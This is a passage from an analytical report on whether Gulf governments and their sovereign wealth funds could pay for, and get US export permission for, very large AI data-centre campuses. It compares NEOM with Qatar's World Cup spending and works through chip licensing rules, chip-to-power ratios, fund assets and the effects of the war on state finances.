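The last row divides the price of the first building by the full cost of the 1.5 GW campus, which is $57 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. That cost is 4.2 percent of Saudi GDP and 18 percent of the spending ceiling. MEED Projects' *DataVolt/ NEOM* values the campus at $10 billion, or $6.7 billion per gigawatt, and gives a completion date of December 2028. The value must exclude chips, and the date is not credible for the whole campus because 93 percent of it has yet to start.

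The other Gulf campuses are at a similar stage. The two buildings visible in Abu Dhabi account for 4 percent of the planned 5 GW, and in October Humain was still seeking a contractor for the first 1.7 percent of Al-Saad.

### Qatar's preparations for the 2022 World Cup

Qatar did build a programme that was even larger relative to its GDP. In December 2010, when it was chosen to host the World Cup, its GDP was about $125 billion. In February 2017 Ali Shareef Al-Emadi, then finance minister, said Qatar was spending almost $500 million a week on major projects and would spend more than $200 billion in total before the tournament. $200 billion is 160 percent of Qatar's 2010 GDP, more than twice NEOM's share of Saudi GDP in 2017. At $500 million a week, spending came to $26 billion a year, or about 16 percent of Qatar's 2017 GDP.

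Most of the money went to infrastructure that the country would use after the tournament, including roads, a metro, a port, an airport and hospitals. Qatar had planned much of this before it won the bid. The stadiums cost less than $10 billion by most estimates, so it is misleading to call the whole $200 billion the price of a World Cup. The total is still a fair comparison with NEOM, which was also a state construction programme with many parts. Audited final figures do not seem to be public, so it is hard to say whether Qatar spent more or less than the minister announced.

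The tournament took place on time in November and December 2022 with every stadium ready, partly because Qatar built less than it had proposed. Its bid included 12 stadiums for about $3 billion, but it ended up with eight for two to three times that amount. The metro opened with three lines, and the government postponed a fourth. The first announcement was a poor guide to both cost and quantity, even though the project was finished.

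### Why one was finished and the other was not

The most obvious difference is the deadline. Qatar could not postpone the tournament if the metro was late, and failure would have been public. The Saudi government set NEOM's target dates itself and could move them.

A deadline is not enough, however, since Trojena had one and still lost its event. Saudi Arabia's preparations for the 2034 World Cup suggest that deadlines mainly determine which projects get money first. The kingdom is building or renovating 15 venues. MEED Projects values these and the training facilities at $22.7 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. Work is going ahead on stadiums outside NEOM, and the one in Al Khobar is due to host its first match in January 2027, Gulf Times reported. NEOM Stadium was the difficult one because it depended on The Line, but organisers can hold its matches elsewhere. Qatar did much the same when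 it dropped four stadiums and kept the tournament.

Income probably mattered at least as much. By the end of 2010 Qatar could export 77 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, more than any other country, and it sold most of this under long-term contracts. Contract prices followed the oil price, so Qatar's income fell after 2014, but volumes stayed steady. Spread over 12 years, $200 billion was about 9 percent of GDP a year, which was a lot, but gas revenue and savings could cover it. Saudi Arabia has run budget deficits in most years since 2014, and its finance ministry now expects a wider deficit for 2026 than it had projected. Foreign investors were supposed to share NEOM's cost, but they mostly did not invest.

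Qatar's gas export volumes happened to be steady during the years when it needed them. It could not count on that today, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has disrupted its gas trade.

The type of project also mattered. Builders know how to make a metro line or an airport, and each is useful without the rest of the plan. Nobody had built anything like The Line, and a few kilometres of it in an empty desert would have had little value. AI campuses are closer to Qatar's infrastructure. A single 100 MW building can earn rent while the rest of the site stays empty, so a campus is easier to start, and also easier to stop after the first phase. Gulf campuses have no fixed deadline like a World Cup. Competition for customers creates some urgency, but if an owner falls behind, tenants can rent elsewhere.

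### How much these cases can support

Qatar finished a World Cup programme worth more than a year of its GDP, so a high share of host GDP does not by itself make a project impossible. NEOM shows that a Gulf government can announce a sum, repeat it for years and spend only a small part of it. Of these two projects, the one with the higher share of host GDP was built, so the share is a poor guide to whether construction will follow.

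These two cases cannot show how often large Gulf projects are completed. Both are famous because of their extreme size, and the two countries differ in income, population and politics. Oxagon adds little as a third case because it is part of NEOM and its outcome is still open. An estimate would need a list of all large Gulf projects announced in a given period, including the ordinary ones that were finished without attracting attention.

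NEOM's spending can still serve as a pessimistic scenario. If Humain built a tenth of its campus at Al-Saad, it would have 600 MW for about $23 billion with chips, or 7 percent of the ceiling instead of 71 percent. Contracts, closed loans and signed tenants are better evidence of how much will be built at a site than its announced capacity. At Oxagon in late 2026, one building was under way, DataVolt had described a loan as close, and a preliminary agreement covered half of the space.

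## American permission to buy chips

A Gulf fund with $320 billion to spend on one site would still need the US government's permission to fill it with chips. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan, but American export law also covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Changing supplier doesn't remove this requirement. When G42 looked for alternatives to Nvidia in 2025, it turned to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm (Kachwala, 2025, *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus*), which are also American.

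### Licensing before May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, sorts countries into groups with different licensing rules. China is in group D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, for countries where the United States restricts missile technology. In October 2023 the Bureau extended its chip controls to more products and countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From then on, exporters needed a licence to send Nvidia's best chips to anyone in a D:4 country.

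G42 had particular trouble getting chips because of its links to China. American spy agencies had warned that the company could pass US technology to Beijing, and in 2023 a congressional committee urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. It later said it no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. The Biden administration agreed to sell it chips in 2024, after months of negotiation over security and a partnership with Microsoft.

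In January 2025 the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide. The rule would have capped most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, at roughly 50,000 of the then-leading chips each over three years. Data centre operators could have exceeded the cap if they qualified as "validated end users", a status with its own security obligations (JD Supra). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which was never enforced. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally repealed it only in November 2026. The older licence requirement for D:4 countries stayed in force throughout.

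### The UAE agreement and the first approvals

The US and UAE governments reached their AI agreement in May 2025. Press reports and analysts put its quota at 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but the Commerce Department's published documents on the 2025 and 2026 approvals contain no yearly quota. The 500,000 may be in an unpublished text, or it may have been a negotiating figure that binds neither government.

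The White House said in May 2025 that the agreement also commits the UAE to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Read literally, this doubles the construction that the UAE has to support. The 5 GW campus would come with another 5 GW in the United States, for a combined cost of $380 billion, or 57 percent of UAE GDP. An 8.4 GW site, the size that reaches the ceiling, would cost about $640 billion with its American match, nearly a year's GDP. But the wording is loose enough that a minority stake or a loan might count, in which case the UAE would pay much less than the full cost of the American half.

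The first large approval for G42 under the new agreement came six months after the announcement, and Fortune (2025) described the Commerce Department as slow to act. On 19 November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which officials have not published. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). Hawkins describes the limit as computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300 processors, which suggests that it counts each processor separately and does not allow twice as many.

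These amounts were small compared with the companies' plans. G42 was approved for 7 percent of the UAE's reported yearly quota. Earlier on the day of the approval, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), and it was approved for about 6 percent of them.

### The UAE's new status, and Saudi Arabia without it

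On 10 July 2026 the Bureau moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5, whose members include India, South Korea and many European states. The move shortened the list of military and industrial goods that need individual licences, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Other A:5 countries generally need no licence for advanced chips. The Bureau kept that requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved buyers, as set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The easier access to chips therefore comes from the exemption, not from the new status that news reports often credit.

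| Buyer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed, no expiry date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, in the UAE | No licence needed, no expiry date |
| MGX, in the UAE | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, or a successful application to join the list |
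| Humain and other buyers in Saudi Arabia | Licence needed |

The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, so a sovereign wealth fund set up as a company, such as Mubadala, could not use it to buy chips directly. It would have to work through G42 or an American company, or apply for approval itself.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips that approved buyers can import. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, wrote that G42 must become American within nine months. This matches the Federal Register, which states that G42's authorisation ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. If G42 has not become a US company by then, it can still apply to stay on the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security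 adviser. The deadline is therefore not necessarily final, but after it G42 would depend on a new decision by the administration.

G42's 2025 approval covered only some of the chips for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Since July, G42 has been able to order the rest. Most of the chips for the other 800 MW should arrive after G42's exemption runs out, because Khazna aims to finish the cluster in October 2028. Oracle and OpenAI have no such deadline and could bring in the chips themselves.

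Saudi Arabia has no equivalent exemption. The UAE was the first Arab country to get A:5 status (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*), and Saudi Arabia does not appear to have gained it since. Even American companies need licences to ship chips there. xAI can ship chips freely to Abu Dhabi but needs permission for the 500 MW data centre it plans with Humain.

Humain's latest plan with Nvidia may exceed its first approval, which allows the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. The plan is for about 6,000 Blackwell chips and 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, EconoTimes reported. It would exceed the limit if a Vera Rubin chip does more than about 1.4 times the work of a GB300, and Nvidia advertises a much larger gain. Humain would then need another licence before the 2027 deliveries, unless it has obtained one without announcing it.

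Political changes in Washington can delay buyers who depend on case-by-case decisions. Nvidia lost its main advocate for Gulf sales when Jensen Huang left in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive, though with less momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to announce fewer new ones and check more carefully who uses its chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress is also close to attaching three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one targets sales to China, and Winter-Levy pointed out that Congress has little direct power over Gulf exports because the executive branch issues the licences.

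### From chips to gigawatts

Humain's 84 MW expansion gives a ratio for converting chips into power:

84 MW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kW per chip.

At that rate, the UAE's yearly quota of 500,000 chips would use about 1.56 GW. Even if the whole quota went to one site, reaching 8.4 GW would take 5.4 years. G42's fifth of the quota would use about 310 MW a year, so G42 alone would need 27 years. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the quota would limit annual spending on the site to about $59 billion, which is 9 percent of UAE GDP and 0.18 percent of US GDP.

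The ratio depends on the chip generation. EconoTimes gives 14 MW for Humain's 6,000 Blackwell chips and 70 MW for its 21,000 Vera Rubins. The table includes a lower figure for the GB300, based on TrendForce's estimate for a full server, and an illustrative future chip that draws 5 kW.

| Chip | Power per chip | 500,000 chips | Time to reach 8.4 GW | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, from server power | 1.9 kW | 1.0 GW | 8.6 years | $37 billion |
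| Blackwell, in Humain's plan | 2.3 kW | 1.2 GW | 7.2 years | $44 billion |
| Humain's mix | 3.1 kW | 1.6 GW | 5.4 years | $59 billion |
| Vera Rubin, in Humain's plan | 3.3 kW | 1.7 GW | 5.0 years | $63 billion |
| Illustrative future chip | 5 kW | 2.5 GW | 3.4 years | $95 billion |

The two Blackwell figures may differ partly because TrendForce's estimate covers only the server, while Humain's megawatts could include networks, other equipment or cooling. If the 84 MW includes 20 percent for cooling and losses, each chip takes 2.6 kW of IT power and the site needs about six and a half years.

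If a quota counts chips, newer models let the buyer add capacity and spend faster, because each chip draws more power and costs more. They slow the buyer down if the quota counts computing power, as the November 2025 approvals do. If a Vera Rubin does three times the work of a GB300, a yearly limit of 500,000 GB300-equivalents would allow only about 167,000 Vera Rubins. That is enough for 0.56 GW a year, so 8.4 GW would take 15 years. The site would have much more computing power per gigawatt, but its cost would grow more slowly. Press reports of the 500,000 figure don't make clear whether the agreement counts chips or computing power.

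If chips last four years, a buyer with a fixed annual quota can never have more than four years' worth running at once. At Humain's ratio that is 6.2 GW, or about 74 percent of the 8.4 GW ceiling. After that, each year's imports would only replace old chips. The site could reach the ceiling only if the owner kept chips for more than five years, or if newer models drew more power.

The quota keeps the UAE much further from the ceiling when spending is measured by the cost of a run. A 100-day run on all the chips bought under a full year's quota would cost about $4.2 billion, or 1.3 percent of the ceiling.

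The quota assumed in these calculations may not have been binding since July. Approved buyers face no published limit, so in the coming months the pace will probably depend more on how many chips Nvidia will sell them and how quickly Khazna can finish buildings. A buyer could in principle order several years' worth of chips at once. But a single site could approach the ceiling only if the American government kept allowing very large shipments for years, and so far it has given G42 an exemption of only nine months.

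### If G42 becomes American

The April deadline explains why G42 might sell a controlling stake. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September it was in exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to discuss confidential transactions.

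To get access to chips, G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in 2024, and by February 2026 it was building a monitoring system so that American officials could check who was using its clusters. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the system "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing.

The American companies on the list can keep bringing chips to the campus after April, so The Next Web overstates the danger to the campus when it argues that no operator can finance several gigawatts on access it has to keep earning. The risk is greater for G42 itself, which would mainly be a landlord without its own chips. The Next Web also argues that American ownership would end the problem, but it might not do so permanently, because the Bureau can amend the list at any time.

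Spending by an American-controlled G42 could still be Gulf spending, depending on who provides the money and who decides how to use it. Suppose a 1 GW cluster costs $38 billion, with 70 percent borrowed from Emirati banks and 30 percent provided by shareholders. If an American company owned 51 percent of the shares, it would put in $5.8 billion and the UAE would provide the other $32.2 billion, or 85 percent. Buying existing shares would not itself pay for any chips, though the sellers could put the cash back into the project. American ownership would not change the cluster's host-GDP share, because that measure depends only on where the site is.

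Control of G42 matters more for the spending ceiling. American majority shareholders would have much less reason than a Gulf state to accept losses for national strategy. If they ran G42, the decision to build past the ceiling would be largely theirs, even if most of the money were Emirati. If Washington accepted a company established in the United States but still controlled from Abu Dhabi, the decision would stay with the UAE. The July rule requires G42 to become a US company but doesn't define what that involves, so it's hard to say whether a new headquarters would be enough.

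### Should clusters this large be in the Gulf?

The main argument against allowing the sales is security. To train or run a model at a site, its developer has to store a copy of the model's weights there, the learned numbers that make it work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that Gulf clusters would give their hosts a chance to steal the weights of the most advanced models, or to seize the computers at a critical moment. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. G42's monitoring system only partly addresses the risk. By Helberg's account, it lets officials confirm that nobody is using the clusters in breach of export rules, but preventing an insider from copying the weights is a different problem. The risk also grows with the value of the models at the site, so it would be greatest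 at a site large enough to reach the spending ceiling.

Links to China are a separate concern. Critics feared that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, Mattone reported. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Security experts also pointed to Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with China and to Aramco's use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, according to Fortune. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that smuggling was easy to detect because the chips sit in two-ton server racks that an inspector can count.

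Counting racks would catch smuggling but not remote rental, which American rules have since started to cover. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* explains. The rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to such companies. This rule addresses the critics' objection fairly directly, but it depends on operators finding out who really owns their customers, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

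Some Democrats object to how the administration made its decisions. In the July rule, it promised favourable treatment to MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). At the February hearing, other Democrats had raised the fact that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, bought 49 percent of the same Trump family venture. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE got its chips because of this purchase, saying the United States wanted to export them anyway. The Next Web noted that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

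Supporters mainly argue that chip sales keep the region on American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) places the 2025 approvals within a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and treats them as a useful precedent for regulating such deals. Sacks warned that refusing to sell to the Gulf would push it towards Huawei. That threat was weak in 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. The UAE's reported quota alone was two and a half times that number. Huawei's output has probably grown since, so the argument may be stronger now. Selling American chips doesn't guarantee that buyers will use American AI models, because Saudi companies can run Chinese models on them.

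The Gulf states and the United States depend on each other. A Gulf government could threaten to close a site, but it would need American approval to replace the chips every few years. Iran's strikes during the recent war showed how vulnerable data centres in the region are. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the war as a reason for the July rule. In the same month, the two countries set up a joint military task force for AI in Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Closer military ties make the UAE less likely to turn against American companies, but they also give Iran another reason to target the campus.

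The remaining arguments for building in the Gulf are investment and energy. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington linked the chip approvals to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. Under the matching condition, the United States should gain at least as much capacity as it allows in Abu Dhabi, a real benefit if the UAE keeps to the condition. The energy argument seems weaker. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could power even a 100 GW cluster with its own natural gas if it relaxed its permitting rules. The UAE would still have to build most of the power supply for a 5 GW campus.

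## Whether sovereign wealth funds could pay for a site at the ceiling

Even if Washington allowed the chip exports, a Gulf state that wanted a site at the ceiling would still need about $320 billion. The argument that it could find the money is fairly strong. Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold trillions of dollars that governments saved over decades, so one year's GDP need not limit what they buy. The funds answer to a few rulers, who may accept a poor return if a project serves a national aim. On this view, US GDP is also irrelevant to the decision, because neither the money nor the people who decide how to spend it are American.

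Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, found that in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar the people who manage the funds overlap with those who direct domestic and foreign policy. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, the company building the campus, also leads the council that reviews the performance of Abu Dhabi's biggest funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026). Those funds could pay for the campus.

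Abu Dhabi has already committed a large sum to one site at short notice. In February 2024 ADQ, then one of the emirate's three main funds, agreed a $35 billion package with Egypt, which was short of foreign currency, and got a long lease on a stretch of Mediterranean coast. The IMF's *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) puts ADQ's own investment at $24 billion, about a tenth of the $251 billion in assets that EnterpriseAM later reported for the fund. The same share of the assets of all Abu Dhabi's big funds would be about $170 billion, a little over half the ceiling.

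PIF seems willing to earn less than a purely commercial investor would. Its return has averaged 5.8 percent a year since 2017, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Mubadala, which invests mostly abroad, earned 10.3 percent a year over ten years, the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported. The periods differ and the funds may measure returns differently, so the comparison is only rough evidence.

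### What the funds hold

The table gives the latest available figure for each of the five funds and compares it with a $320 billion site.

| Fund | Government | Assets | $320 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Abu Dhabi | $1,100 billion | 29% |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | $1,002 billion | 32% |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | $907 billion | 35% |
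| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | about $510 billion | 63% |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | $385 billion | 83% |
| All five | | about $3,900 billion | 8% |

Only the PIF and Mubadala figures come from the funds themselves, and both are for the end of 2025. Estimates of PIF's size still vary. A Caproasia ranking puts it at $1.15 trillion, while Al Bilad's *صندوق الاستثمارات يسجل أرباحاً قياسية بـ65 مليار ريال.. وأصوله تتخطى 4.5 تريليون* (2026) reports that PIF's audited accounts show total assets of more than 4.5 trillion riyals ($1.2 trillion). Consolidated accounts count everything a fund's subsidiaries own, including assets bought with borrowed money, so the lower figure is a better guide to what PIF could spend.

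The ADIA figure is from *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October 2026 analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. KIA does not publish its assets. Universal Asset Owners dates its estimate of $1,002 billion to November 2026, but The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* gives the same number for 2025, so the estimate probably doesn't reflect the war.

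QIA's figure is the least reliable because it comes from KuwaitForex, a currency-trading site whose range for ADIA is well below the other estimates. An error of up to $100 billion in either direction would put QIA's share between 52 and 78 percent, but would hardly change the share for all five funds.

The combined total is misleading because the funds belong to four governments. Kuwait and Qatar have little reason to pay for a campus in Abu Dhabi, and Roll warns that the funds do not act as one and may even compete. Abu Dhabi could draw on ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad, a newer fund that absorbed ADQ in 2026 and holds roughly $300 billion. These three hold about $1.8 trillion together, so a site at the ceiling would take 18 percent of their assets. If the UAE also had to invest an equal amount in the United States, the total would rise to 36 percent. Saudi Arabia would have to rely mainly on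 PIF.

The funds also belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not to the UAE as a whole. Union of Arab Chambers' *Kuwait Ranks First in the Gulf in Wealth Relative to GDP* (2025) puts the emirate's state investments at $2.2 trillion, or 6.7 times its GDP, which implies a GDP of about $330 billion. On total wealth alone, Abu Dhabi could therefore pay for a site at the ceiling, which would cost almost a full year of its GDP but only 15 percent of its state investments.

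### What they could sell

A fund needs cash to buy chips, so what it can sell within a few years matters more than its total assets.

Mubadala alone could not pay for a site at the ceiling by selling only its holdings outside private markets. Private markets, meaning unlisted companies and other assets that can take months or years to sell, make up 42 percent of its holdings, EnterpriseAM reported. The other 58 percent is worth $223 billion, almost $100 billion less than the site would cost.

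PIF has the same problem on a larger scale. At the end of 2025 it held 2.57 trillion riyals ($685 billion) of Saudi assets and 663 billion riyals ($177 billion) abroad, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟*. Its published total is roughly $45 billion more than the sum of these, and some of the difference may be cash. If PIF sold everything it owns abroad and could spend all of that $45 billion, it would have about $220 billion, or 69 percent of the ceiling. The other $100 billion would have to come from Saudi assets. Some of these are shares in listed companies, but a sale of that size would be difficult on the Riyadh stock market. Others are unfinished developments such as NEOM, which would be hard to sell at all.

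KIA is much more liquid. In May, the credit rating agency S&P (2026) estimated that KIA's liquid assets would exceed 550 percent of Kuwait's GDP in 2026. Based on the IMF's latest GDP figure, that is more than $800 billion, or two and a half times the ceiling, although S&P may have assumed a different GDP.

However, the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) keeps most of this money in the Future Generations Fund, long-term savings that the government can draw on only by passing a law. KIA says its other main pool, the General Reserve Fund, serves as the government's treasury, so that money has to cover the budget. KIA also invests mostly through outside fund managers and is closer to a traditional savings fund than its neighbours' funds are. It would probably not build a single enormous data centre.

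ADIA is the most plausible source of $320 billion for one Gulf site. It owns almost nothing in the UAE, and Roll describes its strategy as rather passive, which suggests that it holds a lot of ordinary shares and bonds. If half of its $1.1 trillion were in securities that trade every day, it could sell $320 billion of them and still have $230 billion left. The obstacle is its mandate. AGSI thinks a bigger domestic role would be a major shift for ADIA but would suit PIF, because so much of PIF's portfolio is already in Saudi Arabia.

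The funds that usually build at home therefore lack the cash, while the funds that have it exist to keep savings abroad. Abu Dhabi's rulers could presumably change ADIA's mandate. But foreign savings are valuable partly because a war in the Gulf can't destroy them, and moving 29 percent of ADIA's assets to one site within range of Iranian missiles would give up some of that protection.

Accepting low returns is also more expensive for data centres than for most national projects, because chips wear out or become obsolete. About $219 billion of a $320 billion site would be servers and network equipment. Replacing them every four years would cost $55 billion a year, or 5 percent of ADIA's assets. It would be 6 percent of PIF's assets, slightly more than the fund earns in an average year. Enough rent from tenants would cover this cost. Without that rent, ADIA could keep the site running for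 many years, but it would give up most of the growth in its savings.

### A year of construction against a year of income

A fund can pay for the site without selling assets if enough new money comes in. If the site took four years to build at an even pace, it would cost $80 billion a year. The table compares this with several yearly flows.

| Yearly flow | Amount | $80 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
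| UAE current-account surplus, 2026, forecast before the war | $73.7 billion | 109% |
| UAE government budget surplus, 2026, forecast before the war | $28.5 billion | 281% |
| Investment by seven Gulf funds, 2025 | $119 billion | 67% |
| Investment by Gulf funds, 2026, forecast | $136 billion | 59% |
| Mubadala's investment, 2025 | $39 billion | 205% |
| PIF's investment in Saudi Arabia, average for 2021–2025 | $40 billion | 201% |

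A country's current-account surplus is roughly what it earns from abroad minus what it pays abroad. In December 2025 the IMF expected the UAE's surplus to equal 12.3 percent of GDP in 2026 and to stay between $70 billion and $74 billion a year through 2030. Under that forecast, the surplus would have totalled about $288 billion from 2027 to 2030, nine tenths of the site's cost.

This comparison is too harsh in one way, because labour and other local costs don't have to come out of the surplus. The imported servers and networks would take about $55 billion a year, three quarters of it, although builders would import some materials too.

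The surplus overstates the money available, because it includes the earnings of private companies and of emirates that have no part in the campus. The same forecast put the combined surplus of the federal and emirate governments at only $28.5 billion. The IMF also expected the central bank to add $25 billion in 2026 to the reserves that help keep the dirham pegged to the dollar. The government could redirect some of this money, but not all of the surplus is spare.

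The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in a package announced in March 2025. That averages $140 billion a year, nearly twice the pre-war surplus. The pledge probably includes money from private companies and lenders as well as the state's own capital. The IMF did not expect the UAE to make direct investments at that pace, and forecast only about $60 billion across all foreign countries in 2026. If the UAE takes the pledge seriously, though, a site at the ceiling would compete with it for the same money.

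Mubadala invested $39 billion in 2025 and received $38 billion, mostly from selling earlier investments or collecting income on them, so very little of its spending was new money. A quarter of its investment, about $10 billion, went to the UAE, according to The Circuit's *Mubadala’s assets under management grow 17% to $385B* (2026). The site would need about eight times that amount each year.

The seven Gulf funds invested a record $119 billion in 2025, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Tops List of Sovereign Funds Worldwide in 2025* attributes much of the increase to one deal, PIF's $28.8 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts. The seven funds accounted for 43 percent of all deals by state investors worldwide, according to the consultancy Global SWF (2026). A site at the ceiling would cost nearly three times the price of Electronic Arts every year for four years.

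### What the war has done to state finances

Three months before the war began on 28 February 2026, the IMF forecast that the UAE's economy would grow by 5 percent in 2026. Sergie (2026) reported in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* that the Gulf's contraction is nearly as severe as the one during the Covid pandemic. Outside oil and gas, tourism has suffered badly. The Times Kuwait put the region's tourism losses at $32 billion.

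The effect on oil income is harder to judge, because the war cut exports but raised prices. Before the war, the IMF assumed the UAE would sell its crude for an average of $66.30 a barrel in 2026. At the $95.74 in the IMF's October forecast, the UAE could export about 30 percent less oil and still earn as much as the IMF had expected. Whether it has earned that much depends on how much it can ship without using the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait and Qatar are much worse off because they have no other sea route, and S&P noted the damage to Kuwait's oil production and revenue.

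The UAE's government budgets started with a comfortable margin. The IMF estimated that they would balance in 2026 at an oil price of just under $45 a barrel, assuming pre-war output. Saudi Arabia expects a larger deficit than it had planned. Abu Dhabi therefore looks better able than Riyadh to pay for a large site out of current income, though not one costing $80 billion a year.

Other demands on the funds' money have grown. During the war, a Gulf official told Reuters that governments were reviewing how to use their sovereign wealth. "Once the war is over, we will see the balance sheet", the official said, adding that they would then work out how to cover the losses (Mills, Uppal and Maccioni). Karen Young of Columbia University expected funds to take longer over their decisions while defence, economic stimulus and reconstruction came first, according to Semafor. L'imad plans to invest billions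 in ports outside the strait. For a government whose exports have just been blocked, these are probably more urgent than a data centre.

In March, DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) suggested that Gulf states might spend more of their money closer to home. That could have helped the campuses, but the funds' deals since then show little change. The National (2026) reported that by June only QIA had slowed its investing, apparently to just under $2 billion a quarter. In October, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reported that nearly half of the Gulf funds' investment in 2026 had gone to the United States.

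Martin also gave Global SWF's forecast of $136 billion for the whole of 2026, which should be read with some caution. The funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026), so they would have to invest $82 billion in the second to reach that total. Global SWF ranks 2026 as the second-busiest year ever, but $136 billion is more than the record it gave for 2025, so it must have revised the earlier total or counted deals differently.

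PIF has been more cautious than the Emirati funds. Hancock reported that Kurt Davis Jr, the adviser who said PIF wants its companies to draw less on the state, called Humain's planned share listing "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". Davis works for a consultancy, and PIF does not appear to have published the instruction, but it fits what the fund has done. PIF was already reassessing its most expensive developments before the war, and in 2025 its Saudi holdings fell by 6 percent while its foreign holdings rose by 12 percent. Some of the Saudi fall came from lower valuations, so it overstates how far PIF has held back its spending.

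PIF's profit more than doubled in 2025 to $17 billion. This would pay for about a fifth of one year's construction of a site at the ceiling, and PIF has many other companies to support. PIF is also looking for more outside money, and MEED's *PIF confirms $17bn profit in 2025 report* (2026) describes a widening funding base. PIF asks Humain to find other investors even at 1.9 GW, so it is unlikely to pay for 8.4 GW by itself.

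### Where the AI money is going

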